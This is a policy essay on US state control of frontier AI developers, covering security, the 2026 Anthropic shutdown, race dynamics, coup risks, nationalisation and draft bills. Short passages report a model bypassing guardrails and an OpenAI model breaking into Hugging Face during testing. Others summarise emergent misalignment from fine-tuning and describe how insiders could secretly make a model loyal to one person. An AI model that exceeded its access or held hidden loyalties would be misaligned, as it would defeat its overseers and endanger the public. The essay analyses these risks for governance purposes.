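Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat securing frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives an economic reason. A backdoor that a foreign state hides in a developer's systems for use in a war doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially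 help someone cause mass casualties. That level would stop opportunistic professional hackers but not criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 5, the highest, protects against the most capable states.

Several think tanks and commentators have suggested what the government could do:

- The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* wants intelligence agencies to tell developers, in classified briefings if necessary, which foreign hackers are after them.
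- IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA offer threat detection to developers and to data centres that hold frontier weights. It also wants a small trial of secure inference, which means running a model under much stronger protection.
- The Institute for Progress wants the NSA and CISA to help developers audit their software, which can run to billions of lines of code.

In June 2026, President Trump also told national security agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

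Sharing threat intelligence is probably the easiest way for the state to help, because agencies can collect intelligence that companies can't, and sharing it gives officials no control over anyone. But voluntary help doesn't solve the competition problem Nevo describes. A binding standard for every developer would, although no existing power lets officials impose one on a developer that takes no government money or contracts. An emergency order would come too late, since secure data centres take years to build (War on the Rocks, 2025).

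Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have good reasons to protect their models. Companies do have good reasons to prevent ordinary theft, which helps competitors, but they have much less reason to guard against Nevo's backdoor. A better objection is that governments lose secrets too. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Chinese hackers have breached the US State Department.

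*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) raises a more worrying problem. (Katzke also co-wrote *Soft Nationalization*.) A rival state will keep pace with an American superintelligence project if it can steal from it, and may attack the project if it can't. A project on one guarded site would be easier to destroy. This is a reason to doubt a single giant project, but not much of a reason to oppose auditing a company's code.

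### Stopping a dangerous model

The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the only real test so far, showed that officials can stop a model quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' guardrails, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon, which also builds AI models, checked the claim before officials acted. The public version, Fable 5, was offline for 18 days.

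The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to make software safer. Anthropic had just opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Many of them were customers with a stake in the outcome, but their complaint was reasonable.

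Still, losing a tool for 18 days does far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid, so officials can be right to stop a model on thin evidence if they check that evidence soon afterwards. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would check such evidence and could choose remedies milder than a shutdown. Rasser answers the objection that industry would capture the agency by arguing that one company's untested claim had already determined what happened to another's product in June.

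A power over releases would also miss some dangers that arise in testing, such as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 deals with what happens before a release. In a letter of 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for rules requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do and what goes wrong in tests.

### Commercial pressure and the military race

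A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to its rivals. If the state made every developer wait, none would lose customers by being careful. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act might have a similar effect if the president approved them.

But companies may compete for official favour instead. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government after the June shutdown that companies would now spend their time trying to keep regulators happy. Governments also have rivals. When Trump considered tighter controls in July, he warned against falling behind China.

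*The Manhattan Trap* assumes, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Calls for an American race rest on the same two assumptions. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race would be extremely dangerous. China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave researchers very little time to find new ways of controlling it. Racing would also draw money and people away from research on control.

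They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9.

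The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other side would hold back. Above 10, each would race whatever the other did. People who favour a race think that winning alone would be worth a great deal, so the numbers are unlikely to persuade them. Katzke and Futerman also concede that a frightened government might race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and goes ahead.

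*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on their paper and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. All of this is argument, and the nearest thing to evidence in *The Manhattan Trap* is a war game in which players who fell behind regularly started a military conflict, though they didn't face the real consequences of war.

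The argument applies most directly to the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted. It is much weaker against a reporting requirement or a security standard. Officials could also use the same powers to slow the companies down.

### Orders to loosen a model's restrictions

A government that can compel a developer to be more careful can probably also compel it to be less careful. The only known attempt at this is the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, which officials did not carry out, so there is no evidence of what such an order would do to a model.

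Dropping a clause from a contract doesn't change the model, so the risk depends on how the armed forces use it. Retraining the model to stop refusing requests is riskier, because it may also change how the model behaves in other areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then often gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. But the effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as a security class.

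Based on the second result, the military could fairly reply that a model trained with a clear explanation of why it should help with tasks such as choosing targets might otherwise behave normally. The Pentagon could add that a model that refuses a lawful task in the middle of an operation is also dangerous. Even so, a version that refuses less would be more useful to a thief and would need protection from theft.

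### What outsiders can no longer check

Secrecy is the best-documented harm of state control to AI safety. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models has stopped publishing its findings, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That same month, lawmakers called the administration's approach ad hoc while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

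Only the participating companies know what is in the government's unpublished framework for new models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that if companies were building harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testing institute, which has about eight times the American centre's budget, could lose access to the most capable American models.

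There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. But outsiders with security clearances could check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no independent body can catch a mistake. It proposes using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure buildings and don't depend on the developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time and money but would be a sensible compromise.

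### Foreign researchers

Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the letter of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For up to 18 days, people who might have helped build the models or find their faults could not use them. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that such a blunt restriction can slow fixes for security flaws and split teams. Katzke and Futerman expect that very strict security would also deter good researchers from joining a project.

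Officials have some reason to worry about insiders. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. But citizenship is a crude test, since spies can bribe or blackmail Americans too. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that companies should vet people according to risk, which would let them keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. The June episode was short and affected one company, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people, if any, resigned or turned down a job because of it. A permanent rule would probably do much more damage.

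### Whether companies would still report problems

If reporting a problem can lead to a shutdown, a company has a reason to keep quiet. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any developer would cooperate with government testing if officials could take such drastic action based on results the developer thought were wrong.

The two episodes of 2026 do not settle the question. Anthropic did not report itself in June; Amazon reportedly made the report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself, and no order against OpenAI seems to have followed. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A cautious developer might conclude that reporting itself is safer than being reported by someone else. It might also give other companies less access to its models, which would leave fewer people looking for flaws.

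Other industries have dealt with this by protecting people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system that NASA runs. CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyberattacks, limits how regulators can use what companies report. It does not cover reports that an AI model has a dangerous ability, so developers would need similar protection for those.

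### Whether the agencies have the people

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, and has had no confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that the agency's help had become less responsive. In September, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance, enough to replace about a quarter of the people who left, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

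Axios reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer or been among the first agencies to get access to Mythos. One industry source said staff cuts at the agency had made it harder for companies to know where to send threat intelligence. Some experts had doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts, so rehiring alone may not be enough.

The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a worse position. It gets $10 million a year, which at SpaceX's November rate of about $11 per chip-hour would rent about 100 chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.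 Critics fear that politics or the industry's wishes will now influence its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that new safeguards can't by themselves make up for the weakening and politicisation of the agencies that have to run them. The NSA is an exception in some respects. It is probably well qualified to judge a model's hacking skills, because finding ways into computers is part of its ordinary work, but that doesn't qualify it to judge whether a model deceives its developers or could help someone make a virus.

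Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 to write the testing centre into law and authorise its funding. With a secure budget and a permanent director, the centre could at least test a claim like Amazon's before the Commerce Department acted on it.

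## Who gains power when the state controls a developer

An official who can stop a dangerous model can usually also decide who may keep using it. Some people would rather give that power to an elected government than leave it with a few companies, while others think the government would be more dangerous than the companies.

### Two fears

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signatories, who ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wanted binding government standards. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) drew the same lesson from social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He thinks Congress failed by letting social media companies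 regulate themselves.

Some people in both parties have the opposite fear, that the government will misuse its power over developers. The liberal Center for American Progress worries that a president could use unpublished rules to favour allies. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) expects that any checkpoint built for good reasons will eventually pass to an administration that misuses it.

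### How AI could replace cooperation

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how either fear could come true. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out decisions and workers who keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

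Advanced AI could do much of this work instead. A president with enough capable AI systems would not have to persuade thousands of analysts, hackers and administrators, and armed robots would reduce the need for soldiers. Copies of a model share the same training, so whoever decides what the model will obey decides it for every copy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to gain power. A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him personally, for instance in the armed forces. Someone inside a developer could secretly make a model loyal to them, and that loyalty might spread if the model helped to train its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones. A company's chief executive could use any of these methods, as could a president.

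The most speculative step is from AI doing office work to AI supplying physical force. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a commander whose software followed every order would need soldiers to hold a capital city. But an elected leader who wanted to stay in power might not need a violent takeover. Prosecutors, tax auditors and intelligence analysts can slow such a leader by refusing improper requests, and AI models can already do part of their jobs. Police now read social media posts to monitor critics of AI, and a model could monitor every critic of a government in the same way.

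A more basic objection is that rivals would also have AI and could use it to detect and resist a plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would largely agree, which is why they want several independent parties to have access to the best models. How much protection this gives depends on how many developers there are and who controls them.

### Powers that could give one official exclusive access

No American statute gives an official sole use of a frontier model, but officials could come close to it by combining two existing powers. The Pentagon can buy a model that is on sale, or possibly compel its supply with a rated order, and run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. The commerce secretary could then send the developer a letter like the one sent in June 2026, and the developer might withdraw the model from everyone else. The military copy would keep running, and its American users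 would need no licence.

That letter would rest on a disputed reading of export law, and the advantage would last only until a rival released an equally good model. But even a few weeks' advantage could matter with a model that finds unknown flaws in software. The secretary also chose which "trusted partners" got Mythos back, so in June one official controlled access to a leading model for a time.

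A government that wanted a model loyal to its leader would need either a developer willing to train one or an order forcing a developer to retrain its model. It is unsettled whether the Defense Production Act allows such an order. Contract terms that allow "any lawful use" remove the company's limits on how the model is used, but they don't change whose instructions it follows.

A golden share could give a president personal influence over a developer for much longer. US Steel's charter requires the president's consent for some corporate decisions. If a developer's charter required his consent to change its safety rules or list of customers, he could control those decisions without a statute or an emergency. Seizing a data centre would be more dramatic but much easier to challenge.

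### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the developers of the United States and its allies would concentrate power. A merger would remove the rivals who have the skill to spot misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones. And it would probably work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

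Rules could soften this by letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. Competing companies sell access to their models because they would fail otherwise, but a government project would do so only as long as the policy lasted.

A merger's effects on the race with China and on theft are less certain. Pooling American chips could widen the lead and give researchers time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips, a large bureaucracy might work slowly, and a government that had justified the project as a race would find it hard to stop. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would attract more determined spies, and a very large one could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller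 ones. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China. It concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain.

People who favour one project answer that each independent developer adds to the risk that someone will build a system that escapes control. Having several careful companies does not help much if one careless company can cause a catastrophe. A merger might also slow progress, which some of them would welcome. Aschenbrenner argues that the second fear is a reason to favour a government project, because he would rather trust a constitution, courts and a military chain of command that have lasted for more than two centuries than the chief executive of a start-up.

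His argument is strong against leaving everything to the companies, but weaker against relying on several regulated companies, because courts and Congress would still have authority over them and the companies could check one another. One compromise would limit the public project to the first, most expensive stage of training and let private companies finish and sell the models. Another would have several governments share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a design for this. Under either compromise, somebody would still have to stop the project from exceeding its mandate once it had the best models.

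### Taking the companies into public ownership

Some writers on the left want to go much further than regulation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take the AI companies without paying their owners. He calls this a question of sovereignty and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to do it. Some readers had interpreted an earlier column of his as a bailout plan, and one pointed out how much France paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s.

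The law is against him on both points, since the Act no longer allows requisitions and the Constitution requires compensation. Congress could pass a new statute, but the largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars each, so buying one lawfully would mean a payout much like the one he wants to avoid.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who has also called for public stakes in AI companies, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. An effective ban would keep the most powerful systems from both presidents and companies.

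Nationalisation also appears in proposals with Republican sponsors. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the energy department study ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The Cairo Review found similar wording in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and read it as contingency planning.

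Public ownership would take the models from the executives whom Ackerman distrusts, but it would normally put them under the president. An independent board might help, but a president can weaken one. In 2025 Trump fired several directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, leaving its board with too few members to make decisions. Elections are also a weak safeguard if the fear is that a president will use AI to stay in power.

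### Approvals, favours and incumbents

A government can gain much of this influence without taking over a developer. Loesel explains that if a company cannot earn money from a model until officials approve it, officials can ask for something in return. They might first ask for proof that the model will not help anyone build a cyber weapon. A later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. According to Loesel, Chinese regulators came to withhold clearance for public AI services until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety.

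American officials have set similar political and financial conditions in other settings. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality, but the order did not cover releases. A month later the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. There is no public evidence that officials have made a model's release depend on its politics or on a payment.

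If they did, outsiders would struggle to prove it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In October, Conner still could not say which models the unpublished framework covered. A company that waits longer for approval than its rival has no published standard to point to.

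*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since also asked frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The request is sensible, and several bills would make it law, but Congress has not passed any of them.

Established companies may gain from such a system because they can afford auditors and lawyers and have a say in who gets new models first. Cloud companies gain influence too. The Cairo Review describes them as possible quasi-regulators because of Amazon's reported role in the Fable 5 shutdown. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also a large investor in it, so rivalry probably doesn't fully explain that role.

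Customers limit this leverage somewhat. If they fear that Washington may switch off an American model overnight, they can download an open Chinese one.

### How the checks have performed

The courts offered real but uneven protection in 2026. One judge blocked the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic within a month, but an appeals court upheld a second version of it. No court is known to have ruled on whether the June letter was lawful. A nonprofit watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Such a lawsuit can expose favouritism, but usually long after it has happened.

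Congress did very little. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote at about the same time (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress may do more when Democrats take over both houses in January, since a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature. Congress can also demand changes each time a law that expires, like the Defense Production Act, comes up for renewal.

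Company structures meant to check executives have had mixed results. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, partly for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but keeping him out risked losing most of the staff.

Anthropic's structure is harder to overturn. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. According to *Fortune*'s account of the company's October 2026 filing, the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else, and that voting power lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. Officials who wanted to replace Dario Amodei could therefore achieve little by frightening outside investors.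 The founders' share also protects the company from everyone else, including shareholders who think it is taking too many risks. There seems to be no public case of the trust overruling the managers, so nobody knows how it would act in a crisis.

Employees have sometimes forced a company to change course. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Other contractors took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Resignations have had less effect. Ackerman reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", but both companies went on training models. As in the coup argument, a walkout will do less damage if AI takes over more of the research.

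Rivals such as OpenAI gave the Pentagon less reason to compel Anthropic, but they also made Anthropic's refusal matter less to the government. Amazon's report about Fable 5 suggests that companies do expose one another's problems, as Hadshar and Davidson hoped.

### The bills of late 2026

Three bills would replace this improvised system with a statute. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

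| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not routinely | Always, for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the secretary can block them |
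| Threshold for stopping a model | The government finds it dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | It has not received approval | Unacceptable danger, or "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency |
| Special feature | Least prescriptive | Turns the present informal approvals into licensing | Limits on the speed of AI development |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Emergency halts would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

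That order of events worries people who fear executive power, because for a year and a half the secretary could halt a model without most of the standards and evaluators meant to guide the decision. In practice the secretary already acts without them, so the bill would still be an improvement if it defined the danger clearly.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" without specifying what that involves. Hashim and colleagues mention neither court review nor a time limit on orders in any of the three bills. Companies can challenge a federal agency's final decision as arbitrary unless Congress prevents it, so a bill with no provision on court review would still give developers a better route to court than export law does. But an order with no expiry date would last until an official withdrew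 it or a judge struck it down.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, included a useful safeguard requiring Congress's own audit office to review the evaluators' independence every year (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). That version would also have let the secretary suspend a model's development, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures (Foundation for American Innovation). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered an even longer draft behind that version the best federal framework so far, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

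A separate bill would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The president can dismiss both of them and the homeland security secretary, so the consultation would add expertise without making the decision more independent of the president.

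### What the companies propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that governments should make the rules, and proposes a mandatory evaluation by the Commerce Department's testing centre before the release of the most capable models. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

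This would protect companies very well from political favouritism, since nobody could withhold approval, but it would protect the public much less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement binds only as far as the centre can keep up. The centre could miss many deadlines on its present small budget, and a government that wanted to help a company could keep the centre underfunded. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

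Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Ackerman reports thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and accuses the company of permitting its models to kill up to 50 people. The accusation is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not excuse a company from lawsuits over smaller harms. The burden of proof is a better reason for concern. Requiring a judge's approval would prevent arbitrary bans, but testers who suspected that a model could help make a virus might not be able to prove it before the release.

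### Rules that would limit abuse

The main difficulty is that officials may need to stop a model within hours, but an independent check takes days. American surveillance law handles a similar problem by letting the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps in intelligence cases and then apply to a court within seven days. A law on AI could combine that rule with the limits on Australia's step-in power, under which an urgent authorisation must be put in writing within 48 hours and expires after 20 days.

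| Rule | Abuse it would limit | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The statute defines the danger | Orders given for unrelated reasons | None on the day, unless the definition misses a new danger |
| Written reasons to the company within 48 hours | Vague or invented grounds | None, because the order takes effect first |
| A hearing before a judge within seven days | Long shutdowns on thin evidence | None at first, but it occupies experts during a crisis |
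| Expiry after 20 days unless the judge extends the order | Permanent emergencies | None at first |
| Independent tests before any non-emergency block | Favouring one developer over another | Days or weeks, less if evaluators already work inside the company |
| Published standards that apply to every developer | Approvals traded for favours | Months to write, and updates may lag behind the technology |
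| Outside inspectors get access whenever an agency has a model that others lack | Secret, exclusive use | Little, though more people could leak it |
| Congress must approve any order to weaken a model's restrictions | Models made loyal to one leader | Weeks or longer, possibly during a war |
| Logs of how officials use a model, open to an outside inspector | Spying on opponents or planning a takeover | Almost none |

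Under these rules, Anthropic would have received written reasons for the 12 June letter by 14 June. A judge would have heard the case by 19 June, 11 days before Fable 5 came back, and could have asked whether anyone had checked Amazon's claim. Officials could still have stopped the model on the first day.

Judges may defer too much to the government, as they often do on national security, and the surveillance court approves nearly every application because it normally hears only from the government. The developer should therefore have a lawyer at the hearing who is cleared to see secret evidence. Someone outside the executive should also decide whether to renew an order when it expires. Otherwise officials can keep extending it, as the energy department has done with the Michigan coal plant.

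The rule on weakening restrictions would be the hardest to pass, because it would hinder the Pentagon even when officials acted in good faith. Congress might take weeks to approve a change that commanders needed for a lawful task. An exception for a declared war would reduce the delays, but it would apply when a president has the most power and the courts are least willing to intervene.
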